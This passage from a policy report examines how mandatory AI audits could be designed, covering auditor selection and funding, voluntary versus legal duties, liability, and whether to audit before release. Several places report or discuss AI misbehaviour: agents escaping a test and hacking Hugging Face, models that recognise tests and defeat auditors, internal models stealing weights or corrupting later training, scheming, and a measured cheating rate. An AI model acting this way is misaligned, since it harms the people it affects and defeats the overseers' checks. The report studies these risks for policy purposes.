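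The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for the board, so it doesn't depend on the audit firms for funding.

Inspection seems to make auditors more willing to report bad news. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges. Some countries let the PCAOB, the American regulator of auditors, inspect audit firms there, and others refused. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate profits less. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat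 trial.

Oversight has not made all audits reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. Inspectors choose many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspections also work only if auditors can't predict which audits will be chosen. The accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, through former and current board employees, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

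Andersen's case shows how hard it is to punish a large auditor. A criminal indictment in 2002 destroyed the firm, although the Supreme Court later overturned its conviction. Its collapse left large companies with four major audit firms to choose from instead of five, and officials have since had reason to avoid a penalty that might reduce the number to three.

### How the American AI laws compare

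Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let the developer choose and pay its auditor. The table compares them with the reformed system in Gujarat and with American financial audits. For the FRONTIER Act, the table covers only the independent verification organizations (IVOs), because the bill's yearly compliance audit follows the Illinois model.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who approves auditors | Who checks their work |
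|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A central fund | The state | A second team, on a random sample |
| US financial audits | The client's independent directors | The client | PCAOB | PCAOB inspectors |
| Illinois AI audit | The developer | The developer | Nobody | No routine check |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | The developer | The developer | The under secretary of commerce for AI security | The under secretary, who may order extra assessments |

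The Illinois bans on financial ties and result-based fees prevent crude bribery, but they would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, where an auditor could lie to be hired again. The EU bars platforms from keeping the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Illinois has no such limit, and its law would not stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor, as X did.

The FRONTIER Act's licences would be an improvement, but Gujarat certified its auditors and the German authorities had approved TÜV Rheinland, so a licence alone gives little protection. The under secretary's power to order extra assessments would add much more if a different IVO repeated a random part of the work without warning, similar to Gujarat's re-checks, than if the same IVO reviewed its own conclusions.

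Liability would do little to fill the gap, because the bill would bar lawsuits against IVOs for the kind of negligence the French court found in TÜV's case. This protection is defensible, because the damages from one AI catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, and few firms would enter the market if they faced that risk. But if IVOs are largely protected from lawsuits, officials need to supervise them more closely.

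Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. The simplest alternative would copy Gujarat. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an official would use it to hire auditors and assign them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan is partly similar, since the government would assign some verifiers.

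Companies could fairly object to assigned auditors, who might lack the right expertise or have close ties to a rival. A law could let each developer reject one or two candidates for stated reasons, much as lawyers may object to jurors. That would protect trade secrets without letting the developer search for the most lenient auditor.

The European audits also show the risk of vague rules. Suppose Marlow's safety framework promises to fix serious flaws "promptly", and Marlow tells its auditor that this means within six months. An auditor who acted as EY did with Meta would accept that definition and report that Marlow had kept its promise. Officials could prevent this by defining such words themselves, or by requiring auditors to say when a client's definition is unreasonable.

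### How many qualified auditors exist

There is no reliable count of qualified AI auditors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes standard training and accreditation for them as nascent, so there is no official register to count from. The available figures give only a rough idea of the field's size. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors of hiring software in New York, but comparing selection rates, as those audits do, is far simpler than testing whether a chatbot can help with a biological weapon. For frontier models, a few specialist groups such as METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio appear repeatedly, and most of them test models rather than audit companies.

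Auditor independence is harder to achieve when few auditors are qualified. If there were five frontier developers and six qualified auditors, and each auditor could work for only one developer at a time to protect secrets, a developer that had to change its auditor would have only one alternative, so choosing the replacement at random would be pointless. If the sixth auditor were also needed to re-check the others' work, the developer would have no alternative.

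Organisations could form consortia to carry out more audits with the auditors available, for example by combining an accounting firm's experience of examining records with a specialist group's skill in testing models. Brundage and colleagues recommend this where no single organisation has all the expertise needed. Random re-checks need far fewer people than a second full audit. A legislature that wanted to act on Gujarat's results before the profession has grown could therefore start with a small public team that repeats a sample of each auditor's work, and introduce random assignment later.

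## Is a legal duty needed, or would voluntary audits, disclosure or liability do?

Compulsory audits have a mixed record in other industries, which raises the question of whether less strict measures would work for AI. AI companies already let some outsiders test their models voluntarily, California requires them to publish their safety plans, and people who are harmed can sue. Supporters of a legal duty think these measures leave too much to the companies' discretion.

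### The argument for compulsion

The argument starts from the fact that outsiders can't check a company's safety claims. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. These sources rarely show the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Buyers could in theory solve this by refusing to use unaudited models, but they have limited reason to, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality. For example, Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI agents that hacked it, and someone who dies in an epidemic started with a chatbot's help may never have used a chatbot.

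A careful company could still volunteer for an audit, but it might lose time to less careful rivals. Suppose the imaginary company Marlow and one competitor are each about to launch a chatbot. The table shows Marlow's profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures:

| | Rival hires an auditor | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow hires an auditor | 110 | 60 |
| Marlow doesn't | 150 | 100 |

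In an example with two competing AI companies, if only one waits for an audit, the other launches first and takes its customers. If both wait, neither gains a lead, and a scandal that would hurt the whole industry becomes less likely. Each company earns more by skipping the audit whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn $100 million each. A law requiring both to be audited would leave each with $110 million.

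The result depends on the figures. If customers would pay Marlow an extra $60 million for an audited chatbot, the top row would become 170 and 120, and Marlow would hire an auditor even if no law required it.

Some evidence suggests that competition makes companies hurry. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. But OpenAI also voluntarily cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so companies can sometimes resist the pressure.

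Each alternative to a legal duty addresses a different part of this argument. Disclosure is supposed to let outsiders check the claims themselves. Liability makes a company pay for harm to strangers. A joint promise gets rivals to accept audits together, and a legal reward for audited companies makes an audit worthwhile even for a company whose rivals don't accept one.

### Voluntary tests for the government

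President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department for security testing, so the order partly formalised what companies were doing.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*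 (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", which could be long before its public release. The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

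Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the records (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government then released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). It later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

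Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a developer could train its model to pass a published test, and the questions might help hackers. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the procedure, including what happens after a worrying result. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave to big companies. So a voluntary scheme can also favour large firms.

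The testers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Political pressure could make such a centre too lenient or too harsh with particular companies, and secrecy would make this hard to detect.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

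On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a broader agreement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Because the rivals signed together, each has less reason to fear that an audit will put it behind the other five.

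Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start.

In December the companies agreed to a timetable, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire its auditor by 31 December, but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so some auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check are settled. Stan notes that the companies only "aim" to hold the first board committee meeting by the end of January.

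The accord's main weakness is that each company sets its own internal standards, so it could pass its audit by promising little.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is wider but vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can therefore skip an outside test it considers inappropriate without breaking its promise.

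Earlier voluntary promises had uneven results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was about 50 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The scores may be too harsh, because a company could have protected its weights well and published nothing about it. But without an audit, outsiders can't distinguish that company from one that did nothing.

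Supporters of a legal duty also cite other industries. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing state and European rules, notes that North American electricity companies followed reliability rules voluntarily until the 2003 blackout. An official inquiry concluded that compliance had to become mandatory, and Congress agreed. This shows that voluntary rules can fail badly, though examples from disasters leave out the industries where voluntary rules worked.

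### Disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

This approach costs little and needs no new profession. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a similar federal law and judged that publication was the part the government could introduce fastest, because companies already produce such documents. But the developer writes both the framework and the report, and decides what to black out. Khan adds that a yearly audit of whether a developer followed its framework would not by itself reveal whether the report was complete.

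Outsiders can easily see when a document is missing, even without access to the company's records. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published one some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before.

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was harder to settle. OpenAI's framework called for extra protection against a model acting on its own goals once it reached "high" hacking ability. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model at that level without the protection. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

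The public could judge only from the framework's wording. An auditor could have read internal messages from before the release to learn whether OpenAI's staff had always understood the rule that way. The attorney general could obtain the same messages, but only after deciding that the complaint deserved an investigation. Disclosure helps critics spot a possible breach, but someone with access has to find out whether it happened.

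### Lawsuits and insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to find dangers early, because they must pay for the harm their models cause. It doesn't require anyone to judge a model before release, and companies can choose the cheapest way to look for dangers. They might hire auditors, or they might find that their own staff do the job better.

Lawsuits are already a concern for AI companies. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This unpredictability is a weakness of liability, because a company can't easily work out how much to spend on safety when nobody knows which laws apply. Khan found that OpenAI's federal proposal treats liability as a single principle and leaves legislators to turn it into a workable rule.

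Even a clear liability rule would have little effect on the worst dangers, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $50 million. A safeguard that halved that chance would be worth $5 billion a year to society and $25 million to the company. If it cost $1 billion, liability alone would not give the company enough reason to buy it.

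Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the danger while they still can. This might work if small accidents usually precede catastrophes. But a jury would still have to estimate how close a small accident had come to being a disaster, and auditors have trouble with the same kind of uncertain estimate.

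If developers are liable for harm, their insurers could demand audits. An insurer that might have to pay a large claim would want to inspect the company first, and could charge careless companies more. But insurers have little past data for setting prices. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, which suggests that they would rather avoid the risk than investigate it. A law could require developers to carry insurance, but that would also be a legal duty, with insurers doing the inspecting instead of auditors.

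Audits and liability also support each other. A victim who sues can use an audit report as evidence, and a company that fears lawsuits has more reason to fix what the auditor found.

### Audits in exchange for legal protection

A state could leave audits optional and reward the companies that accept them. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify a developer's safety practices. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

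Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 in September 2026. MLex (2026) describes the signed law as a framework for independent verification organizations to assess AI systems, and mentions no protection from lawsuits. Newsom also approved AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills. But Chris Lehane of OpenAI, the largest potential customer for an opt-in scheme, said the company would prefer Congress to require the assessments nationally.

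A legal shield is worth only as much to a company as the legal losses it prevents. If Marlow expected to lose $50 million a year in court, it would decline an audit that cost more than that in fees and lost time, even in return for complete immunity. The companies most likely to join are those that expect to pass easily. Victims would also lose part of their chance of compensation, which is hard to defend if the certificate turns out to be wrong.

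One advantage of the scheme for legislators who are unsure about a mandate is that California can register auditors and watch them work before requiring anyone to hire them.

### Objections to a mandate, and replies

Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost $1 million or more, which is small for a frontier developer. But official forecasts of such costs can be far too low. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that companies would each spend about $91,000 a year checking their internal financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, excluding auditors' fees. A 2005 survey of 217 mostly large companies by Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance chiefs, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, including those fees.

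Opponents' forecasts can mislead too. Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated for the European Commission that a company with no quality management system for its AI products would need €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Mueller (2021) then warned in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law could cost a small firm up to €400,000. That figure is roughly the highest set-up estimate plus a year's maintenance, so it doesn't apply to the many firms that already have such a system.

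For a large developer, delaying a release would cost far more than the audit fee. If Marlow's new model would earn $5 million a day, a two-week delay for a $1 million audit would cost the company $70 million. Users would also wait longer for the model's benefits, which could include security patches or medical research. This is a strong objection to a law that delays releases, but it barely applies to Illinois's yearly audit, which doesn't delay them.

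**The cost of audits favours large companies.** Khan compares audits and tests before release to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to develop frontier models. OpenAI can spread a $1 million fee over far more revenue than a new competitor can, which may help explain why it supports audits. To offset this, legislators can exempt small firms or subsidise their audits. An audit could also help an unknown company win cautious customers who would otherwise choose a better-known one.

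A favourable audit report could make people trust a dangerous model more than they would have if nobody had audited it. This happened to European car buyers. Independent laboratories tested new diesel cars, but, as *AI Audits* notes, manufacturers paid them and almost nobody checked emissions on the road. Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test and reduced pollution only during it.

An AI model that recognises a test could defeat an auditor much as Volkswagen's diesel cars defeated emissions tests, even if nobody designed it to cheat. The European Union responded to the Volkswagen scandal by adding road tests and independent checks of cars already on sale. AI auditors can similarly examine records from real use, and they can state how much they had to take on trust. Readers may ignore such warnings, so an audit could still give them false confidence.

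The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and the Gujarat experiment showed that auditors hired this way can misreport results in the client's favor. This is a better argument for changing who hires the auditor than for relying on voluntary audits, which give the client even more control. Under the White House accord, for example, a company that dislikes its auditor can legally hire another.

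**Immature standards.** BSA, a software industry association, told MLex that California was moving too fast because national and international bodies are still developing AI standards. Khan similarly points out that OpenAI's federal proposal relies on tests for whether an AI system could escape human control, and that those tests don't yet exist.

The objection is strongest against audits that judge whether a developer has dealt adequately with these newer dangers. Auditors can already check factual questions, such as whether staff tested the final version of a model or who copied its weights. Supporters of mandatory audits add that standards may never mature if nobody has to use them. A law could begin with the factual questions and add harder ones later, provided that officials did not publish an overall verdict in the meantime.

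An American law can bind a Chinese company that sells its services in the United States, but it can do little about model weights that anyone can download from abroad. If audits slowed American developers, users might switch to unaudited models. Trump made a similar argument against restricting AI when he said the race with China would have no second place.

Supporters reply that the most capable models still come from a few companies that American and European law can reach. Auditing those companies would be useful even if others escaped it, just as food inspections are useful even though some people buy from unlicensed stalls. This argument gets weaker as downloadable models catch up, because a dangerous capability that auditors stopped one company from releasing would soon be available from another.

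### What the public and experts want

Most voters in a US survey favoured compulsory testing. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2024) gave 3,610 registered voters a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal. It then asked about AI programs that make decisions with a large effect on people's lives, such as refusing someone a loan. Eighty-one per cent supported requiring these programs to pass a government test before use, and 77 per cent supported letting the government audit them afterwards. Both proposals gave the job to government officials rather than private auditors.

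In a 2025 survey of 3,128 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Few respondents would have known how much development might slow or what they would lose as a result.

*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that companies "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". The statement was about good practice, so a respondent could agree with it and still oppose a law. The researchers invited people who already worked on AI safety and governance, and just over half replied.

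The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56 per cent of a broader group of 1,013 AI experts, and 58 per cent of 5,410 members of the public, worried more that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. All four surveys took place before the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions, and none included a choice between compulsory and voluntary audits.

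### The facts in dispute

The need for a legal duty depends largely on how the six companies in the White House accord respond when auditors report problems. The first reports could arrive in 2027. If auditors criticise their clients openly and the companies fix serious faults before release, a law would add little for those six. If the companies keep the reports secret, replace auditors who criticise them or miss the deadlines, the case for a legal duty becomes much stronger.

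Both sides would also have to know how long an audit delays a company when its competitors don't have one, and how much customers will pay for an audited model. Nobody has measured either. A three-day delay would hardly matter to a company that gained customers from the audit, but a three-month delay could let a competitor overtake it.

A third uncertainty is the size of the likely harm. If AI accidents mostly resemble the Hugging Face hack, with identifiable victims and losses a company can pay, lawsuits and insurance may be enough. They would not be enough for an epidemic that kills a million people, so anyone who thinks such a disaster reasonably likely has a strong reason to want a check in advance.

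When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, researchers could test whether mandatory audits work by comparing what the auditors uncover with what companies had already published or found for themselves. Opponents of a legal duty would have the better case if the auditors mostly confirmed known facts, or if unaudited models from abroad had become just as capable by then. The case for a duty would be stronger if the auditors regularly discovered skipped tests and hidden results that no voluntary reviewer had reported.

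## Should the audit come before release or at other times?

An audit can prevent harm only if the auditor reports while somebody can still act on the findings. A law could require the audit before a company uses a new model internally, before it releases the model, at fixed intervals, or after a major change or a serious incident. Each choice leaves different dangers uncovered:

| When the audit takes place | Harm it can still prevent | What it misses |
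|---|---|---|
| Before internal use | Sabotage, theft or escape while staff use the model | Later training, and filters that engineers have not built yet |
| Before release | Misuse by customers, and the permanent spread of dangerous weights | Harm during development and internal use, and changes after release |
| At fixed intervals | Harm from lasting weaknesses, such as poor security or rules that staff ignore | Models that come and go between two audits |
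| After a major change or incident | Harm from the altered system, or a repeat of the accident | The original accident, and changes that nobody reports |

Illinois relies on audits at a fixed interval, as the FRONTIER Act mostly would, while China requires a check before a chatbot opens to the public. A fixed interval suits the parts of a company that change slowly. If the staff who guard the model weights share their passwords, an auditor can find this in March or in October and recommend the same fix. But a model may be withdrawn from the market before the next audit takes place.

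An audit after an incident comes too late to protect the first victims, but the auditors know what to look for and can secure the records before anyone deletes them. Such an audit also depends on somebody noticing the incident. AISI took three days to notice that agents in its own test had attacked real targets.

### Why a release might have to wait

The argument for auditing before release is strongest for a product that nobody can recall. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, recounts how an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat in 1937 after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining stock. The next year, Congress required companies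 to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can collect the copies the way inspectors can collect bottles of a recalled product. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it or add a filter the same day.

In an invented example, a company called Marlow has a new model with a 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $10 million of harm a day. A 45-day review would certainly find the flaw, and Marlow could then fix it at once. Each day of access to the model brings users $2 million of benefits. Marlow can release the model now or wait for the review. If the model is flawed and Marlow publishes the weights now, people will go on using flawed copies for three years.

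| | Model on Marlow's computers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Days of harm if the flaw exists and Marlow doesn't wait | 45 | 1,095 |
| Expected harm that waiting avoids | $9 million | $219 million |
| Benefits that users lose by waiting | $90 million | $90 million |

In this example, waiting is worthwhile only for the published weights. But the result for the hosted model depends on the harm building up gradually. If the flaw instead allowed a single $10 billion attack soon after release, the expected harm would be $200 million, and waiting would be worthwhile for Marlow in both cases.

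A pre-release gate also gives the company a reason to cooperate with its auditors. Before release, a missing file delays Marlow's income from the model, so its staff have a reason to find the file quickly. During a yearly audit of a model already on sale, Marlow keeps earning while the auditors wait. *Certified Safe* recommends considering such gates partly because they encourage transparency and compliance. Officials may also find it easier to postpone a new product than to withdraw one that thousands of businesses use.

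### The comparison with medicines

Approval regulation is the strictest pre-release requirement. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes it as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and grants a licence based at least partly on them. A milder law could make a company wait for the auditor's report but let it release the model whatever the auditor found.

The FDA acquired its powers in stages. The 1938 law gave it only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. The drug thalidomide later caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it. In 1962, after these birth defects, Congress extended the FDA's time limit to 180 days and required clinical trials to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Today, FDA experts have 6 to 10 months to decide on an application, according to *Certified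 Safe*.

Approval before release needs a product that stays the same, tests that predict its behavior in ordinary use, and a way to keep unapproved versions off the market. A tablet sold in September has the same ingredients as the one officials approved in March. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI fits this approach poorly in several respects.

It is hard to say whether the product is the weights, the chatbot built on them, or the chatbot together with its tools. Officials could approve any of these, and a change to any of them could alter the risk. The possible harms are also deeply uncertain. Doctors running a drug trial can count how many patients develop a rash, but nobody can list every way a very capable model might cause a disaster, let alone give each a probability.

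A model could also harm people who have never used it, for example by helping to create malicious software that infects their computers, whereas a bad drug mainly injures the people who take it. Finally, responsibility may be split between a company that trains the model, another that adapts it and a third that sells the finished service, so the company with the licence may not control the version that causes the harm.

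Carpenter and Ezell think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these difficulties. Their objections are much weaker against a modest pre-release gate, because an auditor doesn't need a complete list of possible disasters to check whether Marlow's staff tested the final version of the model.

The comparison with medicines also suggests that an audit just before release comes late. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that drug companies must submit detailed plans and results to the FDA before and during their trials. *Certified Safe* would similarly involve officials before training begins. The developer would need permission to start a very large training run and would have to describe the planned model, its expected abilities and its security. During training, officials would set the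 conditions for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. This would prevent Marlow from choosing its tests after seeing which ones the model passed.

### Harm before release

Companies often use their most capable models for weeks or months before the public sees them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for about six months. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, 42 days before announcing it. At the time, Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, so a law requiring audits only before general release would not have covered it.

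Internal models can be more dangerous than public ones. Staff may use versions that never refuse a request, and a model that helps with research may have access to the company's code, training systems and model weights. Delaney and colleagues worry that such a model, or an employee misusing it, could steal the weights or secretly corrupt the training of the next model. An auditor who arrived shortly before release might then examine a model that an earlier model had already tampered with.

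The incidents of 2026 support auditing AI systems earlier than release. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test, so the harm did not depend on a release. Even an audit before internal use could have come too late if the company had started with the risky test. Auditors would have needed to inspect the testing environment before OpenAI put the agents in it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), recommends that before using a model internally, companies test whether it "schemes" (covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend) and whether they could control it if it did. Companies would also limit which employees may use the model and for what, and set up a board to oversee these decisions. The recommendations are based partly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which restrict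 access and use inside an organisation. The report is addressed to AI companies, but a law could require an auditor to check that a company had followed its recommendations.

It is hard to say when internal use starts. A company may produce many versions of a model during training and give some of them to a few engineers for an afternoon. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems can change continuously because no customers depend on a stable version. California and New York each have a rule that depends on whether a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither state defines the word.

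A workable trigger would be an event that leaves a record, such as the first time a model gets permission to change the company's code or start a training run. The auditors could approve a set of conditions rather than every version, for example that any model below a certain level of hacking ability may work on a sealed network with its actions logged. Marlow could then test hundreds of versions without another audit, but would need one before it connected the network to the internet.

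Requiring audits only before release could even make internal use riskier. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have growing commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves, because a model that speeds up AI research helps its owner most when rivals can't use it. If the law required a long audit only before release, a company would have another reason to hold a model back and keep using it internally.

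### Four Google models in seven weeks

Google released four models between 30 September and 18 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It announced Argon in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and opened it to everyone 13 days later, in a second post by Kavukcuoglu with the same main title. Carbon went to selected users on 28 October (TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and to everyone on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Google introduced Hydrogen and Neon within the next eight days, in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

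The table applies three possible rules to these dates. It assumes that a 45-day review starts when Google announces a model, that a six-monthly assessment ends on 31 December, and that a yearly auditor reports on 31 March 2027.

| Model | Announced | Open to everyone | 45-day review ends | Age at six-monthly report | Age at yearly report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 14 November | 79 days | 169 days |
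| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 12 December | 51 days | 141 days |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | 27 December | 49 days | 139 days |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | 2 January | 43 days | 133 days |

*(Ages count from the day the model opened to everyone.)*

Requiring the 45-day review to finish before release would have delayed public access to Argon and Carbon by 32 days, and to Hydrogen and Neon by 45 days. Without that requirement, the public would have used each model for the same number of days before the review finished.

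Google could have avoided the delays by submitting the models earlier. To keep its actual general release dates, it would have had to submit Argon by 29 August, Carbon by 26 September, Hydrogen by 28 September and Neon by 4 October. Reviewers would then have been examining all four models at once from 4 to 13 October. Some of the models might also have been unfinished. If so, the reviewers would have made the same mistake as Marlow's staff, who tested an earlier version of the chatbot.

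A 45-day review before release could have caught faults that show up in Hydrogen's behaviour. For example, Gray Swan published the model's cheating rate about three weeks after its release. A reviewer running the same test before release could have reported the result before customers began relying on the model.

The six-monthly assessment would have come too late to prevent early harm, but it could have compared all four models. Suppose, for illustration, that Google had tested Argon thoroughly and then skipped more tests with each new release. An assessor looking at all four models would have seen a pattern where someone reviewing only one might have accepted the gaps as an exception.

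The yearly auditor could have found the same missing tests in the records, but only 133 to 169 days after the public got the models. By then, Neon had long since replaced Argon in the Gemini app. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that change five weeks after Argon's general release. The finding would still be useful for the next model if Google's testing habits had not changed.

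The FDA's timetable would suit these releases even less. If a six-month review had started on 30 September, Argon could not have reached the public before the end of March, more than four months after Google introduced Neon.

### Opening the model in stages

A delay also keeps models from people who would use them for defence. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers exploit them and the software's owners repair them. If attackers already have a comparable model, delaying release to everyone leaves the owners at a disadvantage.

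Staged release reduces this problem. Google first offered Argon to trusted cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind Program and used their feedback to adjust the model's safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026). Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026) reports that Google did the same with Carbon, and that the US government also tested that model. Google made both models generally available 13 days after announcing them.

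Google itself decided when to release each model to the public. It released Neon to everyone immediately, although Artificial Analysis gave Neon a slightly higher overall score than Carbon. A law could make wider release depend on an audit. Marlow might give its model to 50 hospitals and banks on the first day of a 45-day audit, so that these defenders would not have to wait, and to the public only after the auditor had reported. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends assessing the risk again after a developer adds safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer should add more safeguards, stop the release or withdraw the model.

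The selected users represent the public poorly, however. A bank's security team will not try to make a biological weapon, and may never discover that a persistent teenager can get the model to break its rules. Auditors therefore have to attack the model themselves during this period. The choice of early users also affects competition, because a company that gets a powerful model six weeks before its competitors may take some of their customers. A law could limit early access to uses that protect the public, or require the developer to publish how it chose the recipients.

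Developers can't publish weights in stages, since one early recipient could pass them to everyone, but they can run the model on their own computers for a few months before publishing them. Auditors could use the evidence from those months. They would also need to test a copy without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

### Conclusions with an expiry date

A gate deals with the model as it was on one day. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's conclusion to lapse automatically when one of its stated conditions no longer holds. For Marlow's chatbot, the idea might work like this:

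| Auditor's conclusion | What would end it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gives novices no significant help with biological weapons | Further training, a weaker filter, or a new way round the filter |
| The chatbot can't carry out cyberattacks by itself | Access to the internet or to a tool that runs code |
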